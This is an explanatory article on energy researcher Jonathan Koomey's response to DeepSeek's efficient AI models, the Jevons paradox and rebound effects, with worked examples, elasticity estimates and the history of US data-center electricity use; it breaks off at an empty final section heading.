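# Jonathan Koomey on DeepSeek, AI efficiency and the Jevons paradox

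## What DeepSeek announced and how Koomey responded

Jonathan Koomey is an energy researcher who has studied how much electricity computers use since the 1990s, for many years at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, then at Stanford University, and now at his own firm, Koomey Analytics. He told Latitude Media that around 2000, he and his colleagues checked a popular claim that computers used 13% of US electricity and arrived at 3%. He was also on the Lawrence Berkeley team that estimated the electricity use of US data centers for a December 2024 report to Congress.

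In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that seemed to match leading American models despite being trained with far less computing. Investors sold shares in chipmakers and power companies, reasoning that efficient AI would need less electricity than the industry had planned for. Within days many commentators had concluded instead that cheaper AI would be used so much more that electricity use would rise anyway. They cited the Jevons paradox, a 19th-century argument about coal. Koomey thought they had reached this conclusion too quickly, partly because DeepSeek had published a good deal about computing but almost nothing about electricity.

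### The two models and their cost

DeepSeek released two models within a few weeks, and news reports often conflated them. V3, released in December 2024, is a large language model, a program that learns from text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). R1 followed on 20 January 2025, according to Axios' *DeepSeek shakes up the energy-AI equation*. DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base version of V3 to reason through a problem before answering.

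The well-known cost figures are for V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training run at 2.788 million chip hours (one chip running for one hour) on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Initial training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text took 2.664 million of those hours. The widely reported price of $5.576 million assumes a rent of $2 per chip hour. DeepSeek stated in the same passage that this sum leaves out earlier research and experiments, and McDermott and O'Brien (2025) repeated the caveat in *DeepSeek says it built its chatbot cheap*, for the Associated Press. heise online's *DeepSeek*, drawing on the research firm SemiAnalysis, judged that the sum was probably a small part of the total cost. Much of the dispute is about money, but it also bears on electricity use, because the omitted experiments ran on chips too.

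The training run was still remarkably small. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with the run for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performs comparably or somewhat worse and took 30.84 million hours on the more capable H100 chip, eleven times as many as V3. Some of the saving comes from V3's design, called a mixture of experts. The model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token, so each token needs much less arithmetic than the model's size suggests. DeepSeek also did part of the arithmetic at low precision, which is faster and uses less memory.

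Turning V3's base model into R1 added little computation. In the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company counts 147,000 chip hours on 512 chips for these steps, or $294,000 at the same assumed rent. Hussein (2025), in *DeepSeek breakthrough raises AI energy questions*, reported for the news agency AFP that DeepSeek had developed R1 on around 2,000 Nvidia chips, but that was the number used for V3. The error hardly changes the total, because R1 could not exist without V3 and the two together took about 2.9 million chip hours.

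### The market's reaction

The sell-off came on Monday 27 January, when DeepSeek's chatbot was already at the top of the download chart in Apple's App Store. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, which Northumbria University's *DeepSeek claims to have cured AI's environmental headache* describes as the largest one-day loss in Wall Street history. Power companies fell just as hard in percentage terms. In *Can electricity forecasts be trusted in the age of AI?*, Camacho (2025) recorded that Constellation Energy, which had a nuclear power deal with Microsoft, fell 21%, and Vistra, which wanted to build gas plants for data centers in Texas, fell 24%. GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, lost 21%, and the small-reactor startup Oklo lost 25%.

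Six days earlier, President Trump had announced Stargate with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The venture's backers hoped to spend up to $500 billion on data centers and the power to run them. Share prices had come to reflect plans on that scale. Travis Miller, a utilities analyst at the financial firm Morningstar, told clients that R1 showed how efficiency gains threaten power generators. He still expected data centers to increase electricity demand, but by less than investors had assumed. Nvidia's shares rebounded 9% the next day.

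### Training, inference and the missing energy figures

Training builds a model from data, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. DeepSeek's chip hours measure only training, but the coverage moved from chip hours to electricity use in general. Marshall (2025), in *‘Game changer’?*, reported that DeepSeek claimed to use 10 to 40 times less energy than similar American technology. That ratio does not come from the V3 or R1 papers, which count chip hours. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek claimed a "lower energy cost" only for a set of smaller models that it had taught to imitate R1. Jesse Jenkins, an energy researcher at Princeton, told Marshall that DeepSeek "may be an order of magnitude more efficient", but the evidence Marshall presented alongside the remark was the elevenfold comparison with Meta, which also concerned training.

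R1's energy use per answer was much harder to determine. V3's design means each token takes little computation, but a reasoning model produces a great many tokens. In training, the answers of R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, grew steadily longer as it generated hundreds to thousands of tokens of reasoning. If each token took a tenth of the electricity but each answer were ten times as long, there would be no saving per answer. Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer at Victoria University of Wellington, made the same point to Hussein, and the computer engineer Ayse Coskun of Boston University told Marshall that DeepSeek's system used about as much energy per query as its competitors. Neither article gives a measurement to support this. An analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy who had looked for concrete facts about DeepSeek's energy consumption told The Verge that they were hard to find.

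If training used half of AI's electricity, a tenfold saving in training alone would cut the total by 45%, while a tenfold saving on everything would cut it by 90%. John Larsen of the research firm Rhodium Group distinguished between training and inference more carefully than most that week. He told Axios that DeepSeek appeared to show that training could take far less electricity than people had thought, and added that cheaper inference might lead consumers to use AI so much more that electricity demand rose.

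### Nadella's remark and the Jevons paradox

Larsen offered that as a possibility, but Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, was more certain. On the day of the sell-off, he wrote on X, "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and added that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient and accessible.

The name comes from the British economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would lead British factories to burn more coal, according to Northeastern University's *What is Jevons Paradox?* His example was James Watt's engine, which needed much less coal than earlier engines. Manufacturers therefore found many more uses for it, and the country's demand for coal rose substantially. The economist Nouriel Roubini and analysts at Morgan Stanley applied the same reasoning to AI computing within two days of Nadella's post, according to Axios'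 *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate* (2025).

When a service becomes more efficient, it usually becomes cheaper, and people then use more of it, which offsets some of the energy saving. Economists call the lost part the rebound effect. If an improvement should save 100 kilowatt-hours but extra use consumes 30, the rebound is 30% and the remaining saving is 70 kilowatt-hours. The Jevons paradox, or backfire, is the extreme case in which the rebound exceeds 100% and total energy use ends up higher than before the improvement. According to the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons*, this requires demand to be highly responsive to price.

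In his post, Nadella predicts more use of AI, which is compatible with a rebound of any size, and does not mention electricity. Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* (2025) reads the post as a warning to people who were certain that demand for AI chips would now fall. That claim is more modest than the paradox itself and easier to defend. Many people who repeated the phrase "Jevons paradox" were making the stronger claim that DeepSeek's efficiency would make no difference to electricity demand or would even increase it.

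### Koomey's two drivers

Koomey starts from a piece of accounting. Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, name two main drivers of the electricity that computing uses. One is service demand, the amount of computing that people want done. The other is computing efficiency, here the amount of computing delivered per unit of electricity. (Koomey and his co-authors define it the other way up, as energy per computation, and the result is the same.) In symbols:

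$$\text{electricity use} = \frac{\text{service demand}}{\text{computing efficiency}}$$

After a tenfold gain in efficiency, electricity use rises only if service demand grows more than tenfold. The table gives the example of a data center that used 100 units of electricity before the gain. If demand did not grow, it would use 10 units afterwards, so the expected saving is 90.

| Growth in service demand | Electricity use afterwards | Share of the expected saving lost |
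|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0% |
| Fivefold | 50 | 44% |
| Tenfold | 100 | 100% |
| Twentyfold | 200 | 211% |

The last column shows a rebound in the economist's sense only if the lower price caused the growth. Demand for a new technology may be growing anyway, and the formula cannot separate that growth from growth caused by efficiency. A simultaneous rise in efficiency and electricity use is therefore not enough to establish the Jevons paradox, and much of Koomey's disagreement with the commentators is about this point.

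Koomey and his co-authors add a third factor: when the industry grows fast, the number of chips, servers and backup generators that manufacturers can make in a year can limit how much service anyone can supply.

### What Koomey said about DeepSeek

The same report, published in February 2025, carries Koomey's first signed comment on DeepSeek. *New report out today* (Koomey, 2025) describes the report as a collaboration between his firm, Koomey Analytics, and the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington organization that works with both main US parties. His co-authors were Zachary Schmidt, a researcher at the firm, and Tanya Das, who directed AI and energy technology policy at the Center. R1 appeared while the report was in publication, so the three added an authors' note to the executive summary. They wrote that DeepSeek's model "reportedly" ran more efficiently and cost much less to develop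 than its rivals. They took this to underscore their finding that innovations in software, algorithms and training methods could reduce AI's future electricity demand "compared to previous expectations".

Those last words make the note a claim about forecasts. Koomey, Schmidt and Das did not predict that electricity use would fall. If a utility had expected data centers' electricity use to triple and it only doubled, the note would still be right. The note is also not a reply to Nadella. The report does contain a short passage disputing the idea that efficiency gains in computing always raise energy use, but that passage doesn't mention Nadella or DeepSeek.

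Nvidia funded the report, according to its acknowledgements. Koomey also disclosed there that he was receiving money for other work on data-center electricity from the chipmaker AMD, Amazon, Microsoft, the chip-design software company Cadence Design Systems and his old laboratory. It is not obvious which conclusions would favor Nvidia. The company gains when customers expect boundless demand for AI chips, and the report treats that demand as deeply uncertain. But Nvidia also gains if regulators stop worrying that data centers will overwhelm the grid, and the report's finding that national electricity demand had not grown rapidly up to 2023 could ease that worry. That finding rests on federal data that anyone can check.

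Koomey spoke at more length in March 2025 on *Catalyst*, a Latitude Media podcast whose host, Shayle Kann, invests in energy companies. Kann had invited him as a dissenter. Kann said that everyone had panicked briefly over DeepSeek, remembered the Jevons paradox and gone back to announcing enormous data centers, but that Koomey was "not part of everyone". Koomey brought up DeepSeek while criticizing how analysts make load forecasts, the projections of electricity demand that utilities use for planning. He said many analysts simply adopt Nvidia's sales projections, which leave open how customers will use the chips and whether some innovation will let them get much more out of the same hardware. He gave the example of DeepSeek, which had reached similar scores on accuracy tests with much less computing and at much lower cost.

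That description fits the V3 paper. A later remark in the interview, that DeepSeek "seemed to show orders of magnitude improvement", goes further than the paper, since eleven times fewer chip hours is one order of magnitude, and only in training. Kann was the one who said "more than an order of magnitude less energy". Koomey did not challenge this and turned to Nadella, whom he understood to be arguing that electricity demand would keep growing massively because demand for AI was in effect infinite. Nadella's post did not go that far, though others were using it to make that argument. Koomey wanted people to examine the assumption of infinite demand. He did not predict that total electricity use would fall, and allowed that data-center use might well double again.

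Koomey and Eric Masanet, a longtime data-center energy analyst at the University of California, Santa Barbara, mention DeepSeek only once in *Understanding AI Energy Use* (February 2026), as an example of new technologies that deliver similar services "at much lower training costs". Their note a year earlier had also repeated the report that the model ran more efficiently. The newer wording is narrower and closer to what DeepSeek had documented.

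The example appears under service demand rather than efficiency, which is odd but defensible. DeepSeek used Nvidia chips like everyone else, and its main achievement was to need fewer computations for a model of a given quality. That lowers service demand if demand is measured in computations, but counts as a gain in efficiency if demand is measured in answers of a given quality. Both approaches give the same electricity use, as long as the calculation uses one unit throughout. In the same article, Koomey and Masanet wrote that demand for AI services was growing faster than efficiency, but denied that the efficiency gains were the cause.

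## Koomey's economic argument against the Jevons paradox

Koomey accepts that people use more of a service when it gets cheaper, but he disputes how much more they use and whether energy efficiency makes AI cheaper. He has made parts of this argument in the February 2025 report, the *Catalyst* interview a month later and the 2026 article with Masanet.

### Energy as one cost among several

In two paragraphs on the Jevons paradox in their 2025 report, Koomey and colleagues wrote that lower costs can drive adoption, but whether the extra use cancels the saving depends on the technology's net benefits, meaning its value to users minus all its costs to them. Energy is only one of those costs. A company that runs AI models also pays for chips and buildings, so a chip that does the same work with half the electricity makes the service only slightly cheaper.

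Koomey and colleagues also counted the equipment that a new technology replaces. When a company buys two efficient servers and retires ten old ones, the old servers' electricity use is subtracted from the total. This point is weaker for AI than for ordinary computing. They described customers buying as many AI servers as the industry could make, and owners who cannot get enough chips have little reason to switch off old ones.

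They concluded that better energy efficiency does not necessarily raise the consumption of energy or computing. They agreed that people will quickly adopt a new technology with large net benefits, and that consumption of its inputs, including electricity, will then rise. But they wrote that this story is "not primarily about energy efficiency", because technological change is what lowers the cost and drives adoption. The distinction matters for DeepSeek because its technological change lowered cost and electricity use together.

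### The size of a typical rebound

Koomey gave a number on *Catalyst*. An efficient car is cheaper to run, so people drive it a little more, he told Latitude Media, but effects of this kind usually come to 10 to 20%. As a formula,

$$\text{rebound} = 1 - \frac{\text{actual saving}}{\text{expected saving}}$$

If a data center that uses 100 units of electricity doubles its computing efficiency, it needs only 50 units to meet the same demand, so the expected saving is 50 units. A 20% rebound cancels 10 units of that saving, leaving 40. The data center then uses 60 units, and demand for its services has grown by 20%.

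Koomey expected small effects because energy is a small share of spending, about 7 or 8% of GDP by his estimate. Doubling the energy efficiency of everything would therefore lower costs across the economy by about 4%, which would leave people little extra money to spend.

The US Department of Energy assumes a 10% rebound for car standards, a figure the economist Gernot Wagner defends in *Nature comment*. Some estimates for whole economies are higher. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation in which every sector becomes 5% more energy-efficient. The rebound is 30% in the short run and 50% in the long run, so energy use falls by 3.5% at first and 2.5% eventually. Both rebounds are well above Koomey's range but far below backfire.

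Koomey had argued about this question before. In 2011 the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, published a review arguing that rebound could erode much, and in some cases all, of the savings expected from efficiency. Jesse Jenkins, who later commented on DeepSeek's efficiency, co-wrote the review. It relied heavily on an unpublished paper by Harry Saunders, a senior fellow at the institute. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding Energy Efficiency Rebound*, Saunders had coined the name "Khazzoom-Brookes postulate" for the idea that greater energy efficiency increases energy consumption. In the unpublished paper, he calculated rebound in 30 sectors of the US economy from 1960 to 2005 and found large rebounds, and even backfire, in several industries.

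In *A critique of Saunders' 'historical evidence for energy efficiency rebound'* (2016), Koomey and Danny Cullenward, an energy economist and lawyer, attacked Saunders' data. Saunders had used national average energy prices, but a factory responds to the price it pays for its next unit of energy in its own industry and state. Industrial electricity prices vary widely between states and are typically well below the average for all customers, so the national figures misstate the price that most factories faced. In a blog post about the critique, *Everyone makes mistakes on the rebound*, Cullenward and Koomey called the findings of high rebound and backfire "wholly without support".

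The Breakthrough Institute's *Rebound Critics Misfire* replied that regional price differences matter little, because the estimates depend on measures of how readily firms swap energy for other inputs. Saunders defended the results in the same journal in *Response to Cullenward and Koomey critique* (2017). Cullenward and Koomey had already dismissed the institute's reply in *More excuses from the Breakthrough Institute on data quality*.

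If the critique is right, it removes a piece of evidence for backfire but doesn't provide any evidence against it. For such evidence, Cullenward and Koomey appealed to the wider literature, writing that energy economists agree that backfire is "exceedingly rare" and that rebound is unlikely to cancel most of the expected savings. In 2016, there was no market for large language models on which to test either statement.

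### Why the source of the saving matters

How much of this carries over to AI depends on how far an efficiency gain lowers the price, and on how customers respond. Economists measure the response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. For large price changes it is simplest to hold the elasticity, ε, constant:

$$\frac{\text{new demand}}{\text{old demand}} = \left(\frac{\text{new price}}{\text{old price}}\right)^{-\varepsilon}$$

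The next two examples use invented numbers. In both, a data center initially uses 100 units of electricity, the electricity needed for each answer halves, and the operator passes the whole cost saving on to customers.

If energy is 10% of the cost of computing and a new chip doubles energy efficiency without changing any other cost, the price falls by only 5%. Demand would have to double for electricity use to return to its original level, which takes a price elasticity of about 13.5 (ln 2 divided by −ln 0.95). Few products have customers that sensitive to price. Koomey would say only that energy is more than 1% of a data center's costs and less than half, but his conclusion holds even at half. The price would then fall by 25%, and electricity use would rise only if the elasticity were above 2.4.

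Suppose that a better algorithm halves the number of computations behind each answer. The operator needs half as many chips, half as much building space and half the electricity, so the price halves. An elasticity of 1 is then enough to double demand and cancel the saving, and any higher elasticity produces backfire.

| Price elasticity of demand | Electricity use (and rebound) if only energy efficiency doubles | Electricity use (and rebound) if the whole cost halves |
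|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 (3%) | 71 (41%) |
| 1.0 | 53 (5%) | 100 (100%) |
| 1.1 | 53 (6%) | 107 (114%) |
| 2.0 | 55 (11%) | 200 (300%) |

DeepSeek's efficiency gain came more from its algorithms than from its chips. Every chip hour that V3's design avoided saved money on hardware and buildings as well as power. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds a 63-fold gap between American and Chinese training costs and attributes it to model design, chiefly the mixture-of-experts approach that V3 uses. The price of a given amount of computation did not differ significantly between the two countries. Koomey's point that energy is a small share of costs is therefore a weak argument against backfire here, since the design saved on more than energy.

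DeepSeek documented a saving in training, but customers pay for inference. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimates that inference prices are 0.43% lower when training costs are 1% lower. At that rate, halving the training cost would go with a price about 26% lower. That would attract fewer extra customers than halving the price, which supports Koomey's argument. The estimate shows only an association, and models that are cheap to train are often cheap to run for the same reasons.

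Koomey's optimism about efficiency complicates his argument about rebound. He told Latitude Media that the industry would pursue efficiency because energy and capital are "huge parts of their total cost". Improvements that save both are the most likely to lower the price substantially and so cause a large rebound.

### The premise of infinite demand

Koomey thought the Jevons argument rested mainly on an assumption of infinite demand. Kann summarized the argument as saying that, with "sort of endless potential demand", a gain like DeepSeek's would just lead to far more AI and make no difference to energy use. Koomey replied that people's use of a service depends on its value to them, and that demand may level off. But if an algorithm lowers the whole cost, the Jevons argument requires only an elasticity of demand above 1, not infinite demand.

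Kann then proposed a weaker premise, that demand might be finite but orders of magnitude above present use, in which case the supply of chips, transformers and power would limit growth. If power is the limit and customers want more AI than it can support, doubling efficiency yields twice as much AI from the same electricity, a rebound of exactly 100%. That falls just short of the Jevons paradox, but a utility's load would not fall. Koomey called this effectively the same assumption as infinite demand and asked whether it was true, given his doubts about the technology's reliability and revenue. When Kann said that demand would not be the limiting factor in the near term, Koomey added only "in the next few years".

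*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) opposes Koomey's general outlook but, like him, treats the limits of demand as decisive. It says earlier efficiency gains, such as those that kept data centers' electricity use nearly flat from 2010 to 2018, succeeded because demand for computation was finite.

### Whether efficiency caused the growth

In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025), Luccioni (of the AI company Hugging Face), Strubell (Carnegie Mellon University) and Crawford (Microsoft Research) make a more careful case than Nadella's post. They call it "highly plausible", not certain, that more efficient AI will consume more resources overall. They agree with an earlier article by Koomey and Masanet that forecasters in the dot-com years exaggerated computing's energy use, but deny that AI must follow the same course.

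They distinguish direct from indirect rebounds. A direct rebound is extra use of the product that became more efficient. Their evidence is that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though the hardware was becoming more efficient. An indirect rebound is extra consumption elsewhere, as when drivers spend their fuel savings on a flight. Their AI examples are smart speakers and phones that people replace to run the newest AI features. They add that rebounds across the whole economy can be especially large for general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and electricity. If AI is one of these technologies, Koomey's comparison with cars is a poor guide to its rebound effects.

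The chip shipments are weak evidence of rebound, because demand may have been growing anyway. *Expert Assessment* (2025) gives a more direct example from Meta, where electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged "additional novel AI use cases". This identifies a cause but does not measure how much of the growth it explains.

In 2026, Koomey and Masanet denied that efficiency was the cause and attributed the growth to the fact that "a new technology is expanding quickly". They offered no measurement either. Measuring the effect of efficiency is hard because the same observed electricity use is consistent with different effects, depending on how much demand would have grown without the efficiency gain. If computing efficiency doubles while service demand grows sixfold, electricity use rises from 100 units to 300. If demand would have grown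 fivefold without the gain, electricity use would have reached 500. The expected saving was then 250 units and the actual saving was 200, a rebound of 20%. If demand would only have doubled without the gain, electricity use would have reached 200, and the gain has caused backfire.

The two sides are closer on indirect effects. Koomey and Masanet accept that applying AI across the economy could raise or lower energy use, that nobody can know in advance which, and that good scenarios should include possible rebound effects. Koomey objects to treating a large rebound as inevitable.

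### Measured elasticities

Estimates of the price elasticity of demand for AI are recent and inconsistent. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) reports finding no estimates for matrix multiplication, the arithmetic at the core of AI models. The closest estimates it cites are for rented cloud computers, at 1.2 for Amazon's early service in 2013 and about 0.5 in a more recent study.

Two groups have used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach hundreds of AI models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Midha and colleagues (2026) compared models and found that those priced 10% lower had only 0.5 to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. But better models tend to cost more and attract more users, which hides the effect of price. Aubakirova and colleagues also reported "some evidence" of the Jevons paradox among cheap, capable models, whose total use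 rose sharply as developers built them into more products. They did not attempt a causal analysis.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, addressed the quality problem by studying open models, which several companies can sell at different prices. They estimated an elasticity of 0.55 without adjusting for differences between models, and 1.08 when they compared prices within each model. Their preferred estimate is 1.11, which they obtained by comparing sellers of the same model on the same day and adjusting for lasting differences between sellers.

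Demirer and colleagues judged that the Jevons paradox was unlikely to operate in the short run, even though an elasticity of 1.11 looks like backfire. (Two of the four work at Microsoft, whose chief executive had proclaimed the paradox that January.) When one seller cuts its price, many of its new customers come from rival sellers of the same model, which adds nothing to total use, so the elasticity for the whole market must be smaller. Some of the measured response also comes from OpenRouter's software, which can automatically steer requests to cheaper sellers. Their test concerns total spending, so it applies to electricity only where an innovation lowers cost and electricity use in proportion, as a better algorithm does.

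These results support Koomey against the claim that backfire is inevitable, but they don't support a rebound of 10 to 20% for an innovation like DeepSeek's. If an algorithm halves the total cost, a rebound that small requires an elasticity between 0.14 and 0.26. With an elasticity of 0.5, the more recent cloud estimate, the rebound is 41%.

Demirer and colleagues left open the possibility of a larger response over several years, since firms take time to decide how to use AI. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reported that token prices had fallen 43% while token use among a panel of business customers had grown 11.1-fold and their spending 4.7-fold. The models also improved and many firms were adopting AI for the first time, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of that growth to price, which would give an elasticity of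 about 4. Some of the price cuts also came from sellers accepting thinner margins because of competition, which saves no electricity. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports an elasticity above 1 after a halving of price, but in a simulated market.

### Bigger models as a form of rebound

Customers have also used efficiency gains to get better answers, which token counts don't measure. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price paid per token hardly changed during 2025, as customers kept moving to more capable models.

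Koomey has conceded that AI developers did much the same. In the 2025 report, he and his colleagues wrote that researchers had "plowed all efficiency gains back" into performance, so electricity use increased. Koomey and Masanet repeated the point a year later, with "often" in place of "all". This fits the definition of rebound, because researchers did more computing as it became cheaper, which erased the expected saving.

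The size of this rebound again depends on which costs fell. If the total cost of each computation halves, a laboratory with a fixed budget can buy twice as many, a rebound of exactly 100%. If only the energy cost of each computation halves, and energy was 10% of the total, the laboratory can buy about 5% more. Neither case is backfire, so for electricity use to rise, as Koomey says it did, budgets had to grow as well. They may have grown because each dollar bought a more capable model, which would be backfire, or because companies were competing to develop a new technology and would have spent more anyway.

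Koomey and his co-authors do not settle which it was. They expect the next phase to be different because costs and benefits had little influence on the early experiments, whereas businesses will pay only for models whose benefits justify the cost. That may restrain spending on the largest models, but a cost-conscious company will still buy more computing if cheaper computing makes a bigger model profitable.

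## What the history of data centers shows about efficiency and electricity use

Since economic reasoning doesn't settle how large the rebound will be, Koomey relies heavily on history. From 2010 to 2018, data centers did several times more computing with almost no extra electricity, and Koomey thinks AI could follow a similar path once its boom runs into physical limits. He helped measure how much electricity data centers used, work that began with a dispute over the electricity use of the early internet.

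### The claim that the internet would need half the grid

In May 1999, Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. The article appears in Mills and Lovins's *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999), a collection of the letters and emails that followed. Huber and Mills accepted that chips were becoming more efficient but argued that demand for computing was growing far faster, much as people now argue about AI. They estimated that the internet used 8% of US electricity and that all computers used 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half the grid's electricity within a decade.

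Huber and Mills had assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts. Two researchers at Lawrence Berkeley, writing to Forbes with colleagues from industry and government, put a PC and monitor at about 150 watts and added that Huber and Mills had counted twice as many business PCs as existed. Koomey's group then redid the calculation with measured data and cut the internet's share by a factor of eight, to about 1%. *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’* (Koomey, 2000) lowered the 13% figure to about 3%, even with telephone networks and the manufacture of the equipment included. Koomey also cited national statistics showing that electricity sales had grown 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 but only 2.1% a year since then, just as internet use was taking off.

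By 2010, data centers used about 2% of US electricity, according to Trellis. That figure leaves out the PCs and chip factories that Huber and Mills had counted, but they had still been wildly wrong. Their main error was about how much electricity computers already used, so we can't learn much from it about whether efficiency can restrain a real boom like the one that was just beginning in data centers.

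### From doubling to a plateau

Growth in the electricity use of the world's data centers slowed markedly after 2005. Koomey estimated that their use roughly doubled from 2000 to 2005, rising about 16% a year, and then grew about 9% a year until 2010. The environmental research group WRI gives lower figures of 90% growth from 2000 to 2005, or about 14% a year, and 24% from 2005 to 2009, or about 5.5% a year.

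Koomey's case centers on what happened next. He co-wrote *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020), an article in Science that disputed claims that data centers' energy use had doubled over the previous decade. Masanet and Lei (2020) explain in *How much energy do data centers really use?* that the higher estimates came from scaling up an old figure in line with internet traffic or investment. That method accounts for growth in demand but misses most of the growth in efficiency. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues instead made a bottom-up estimate, based on the number of servers, drives and other equipment in use and the power each draws.

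They found that electricity use rose from 194 terawatt-hours in 2010 to 205 in 2018, an increase of only 6%. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) Over the same period, according to Koomey's *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020), the number of compute instances grew 6.5-fold. A compute instance is a virtual machine, a software copy of a computer that shares a physical server with others. Dividing one change by the other gives the change in electricity per instance:

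$$\frac{205/194}{6.5} \approx 0.163, \qquad 0.163^{1/8} \approx 0.80$$

Electricity per instance therefore fell by about 20% a year for eight years, so each kilowatt-hour supported about 25% more instances every year. Demand grew almost equally fast, at about 26% a year, which kept total electricity use nearly flat. A modest change in either rate would have ended the plateau.

*How much energy do data centers use?* gives two estimates for 2020, 196 terawatt-hours from Masanet's group and 400 from the researcher Hintemann, and treats both groups' models as credible. If the higher figure is closer to the truth, electricity use may not have been as flat as the lower estimate suggests. The efficiency gain is less in doubt, because even if electricity use had doubled from 2010 to 2018, electricity use per instance would have fallen by more than two-thirds.

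### Where the savings came from

Better chips were one source of the efficiency gains. For decades, engineers made transistors smaller and lowered their voltage at the same time, which cut the energy each operation used. According to Koomey and colleagues, the computing a machine could do per unit of electricity at full load doubled every 1.6 years until 2000. Then the voltage approached the minimum at which silicon works reliably, and the doubling time lengthened to 2.6 years. Over a decade, the older rate multiplies efficiency by 76 and the newer one by 14. The plateau came when chip efficiency was improving more slowly than in the 1990s, so something else must have helped.

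Much of that help came from using servers more fully. A company that had given each program its own mostly idle server could now run many programs on one. According to Koomey, the number of servers per workload fell by a factor of five, so 6.5 times as many workloads needed only 30% more servers. The energy that storage drives used per terabyte also fell by a factor of almost ten.

Meanwhile, companies were moving their computing from their own server rooms to hyperscale data centers, the very large facilities run by firms such as Google and Amazon. These keep their servers busier and use much less electricity for cooling. Overhead such as cooling is usually measured by dividing a data center's total electricity use by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. Across the industry, this ratio fell by 25% from 2010 to 2018. Without that improvement, the same equipment would have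 needed about 273 terawatt-hours in 2018 instead of 205, and electricity use would have risen 41% instead of 6%.

### Booms, limits and redesign

Koomey sees this history as a cycle. In a boom, companies install equipment as fast as they can and pay little attention to efficiency. Electricity use then climbs until it becomes expensive or hits a physical limit, and engineers work to reduce it. Koomey and colleagues saw the same shift toward efficiency beginning in AI, where companies started to care about it once they had trouble deploying more servers.

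He illustrated the point for Latitude Media with a story from Lawrence Berkeley. The supercomputer team told the laboratory's director, Steven Chu, that a planned machine would need 40 megawatts. Chu answered that the laboratory didn't have that much power and told the team to redesign the machine. The new design needed 16 or 18 megawatts.

The story shows that a firm limit can lead people to find savings they hadn't looked for. But the saving was measured against a plan, and the laboratory still had to supply 16 or 18 megawatts to a new machine. Chu could also refuse, whereas an AI company that one utility turns away can try another. Koomey and colleagues describe developers approaching utilities in several states at once. Such limits may delay or move a project without forcing anyone to redesign it.

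Kann asked whether electricity use was likely to follow the pattern of 2000 to 2020, a spike followed by a much longer period of slow growth. Koomey called that a reasonable way to think about it but would not say how long the spike might last, because that depends on demand.

### What engineers can still improve

With transistors shrinking more slowly, Koomey expects further gains from four other sources:

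- Hardware architecture is the arrangement of a chip's parts. When engineers could no longer keep raising chip speeds, they put several processors, called cores, on one chip to work in parallel.
- Better software does the same calculation with less wasted effort.
- A better algorithm needs fewer calculations. Koomey's example was the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities.
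- Special-purpose chips do one job much more efficiently than a general processor can.

To show how much these could achieve, Koomey and colleagues cited a 60,000-fold improvement in matrix multiplication from *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020). Matrix multiplication is the main arithmetic in AI models, but the details of the example show why AI can't become tens of thousands of times more efficient by this route.

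The task is to multiply two square tables of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and columns. Mytton's *Paper notes* gives the exact gain in the article as 62,806-fold. Schardl's *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (2023) lists the steps in a version taught at MIT, where the total gain is slightly smaller.

| Program | Running time in seconds | Speed compared with the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program in Python | 21,042 | 1 |
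| Same program in C | 1,156 | 18 |
| Loops reordered and compiler optimization switched on | 54.6 | 385 |
| Work spread over 18 cores | 3.04 | 6,921 |
| Work split into pieces that make better use of fast memory | 1.30 | 16,197 |
| Instructions that process several numbers at once | 0.39 | 53,292 |

Python is convenient for programmers but slow at this kind of work, because the computer interprets each instruction while the program runs. According to Leiserson's lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (2018), the first version reached 0.00075% of the machine's top speed. The last version reached 42%, so further tuning on the same machine could make it at most 2.4 times faster.

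AI developers use routines that chipmakers have already tuned, rather than starting from the Python program at the top of that table. In Schardl's comparison, Intel's routine ran 51,497 times faster than that program without any hand-tuning by the user. AI computing already had most of this gain before the current boom began. The table also measures time rather than electricity. A program that keeps 18 cores busy draws more power than one that uses a single core, so the energy saving is smaller than the gain in speed.

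Leiserson and colleagues expected future gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. Some of the savings from special-purpose hardware have already been made, since the chips that run AI are specialized for parallel arithmetic. Algorithms look more promising, and DeepSeek's training run is better evidence for Koomey on this point than the matrix example.

### Whether AI can repeat the pattern

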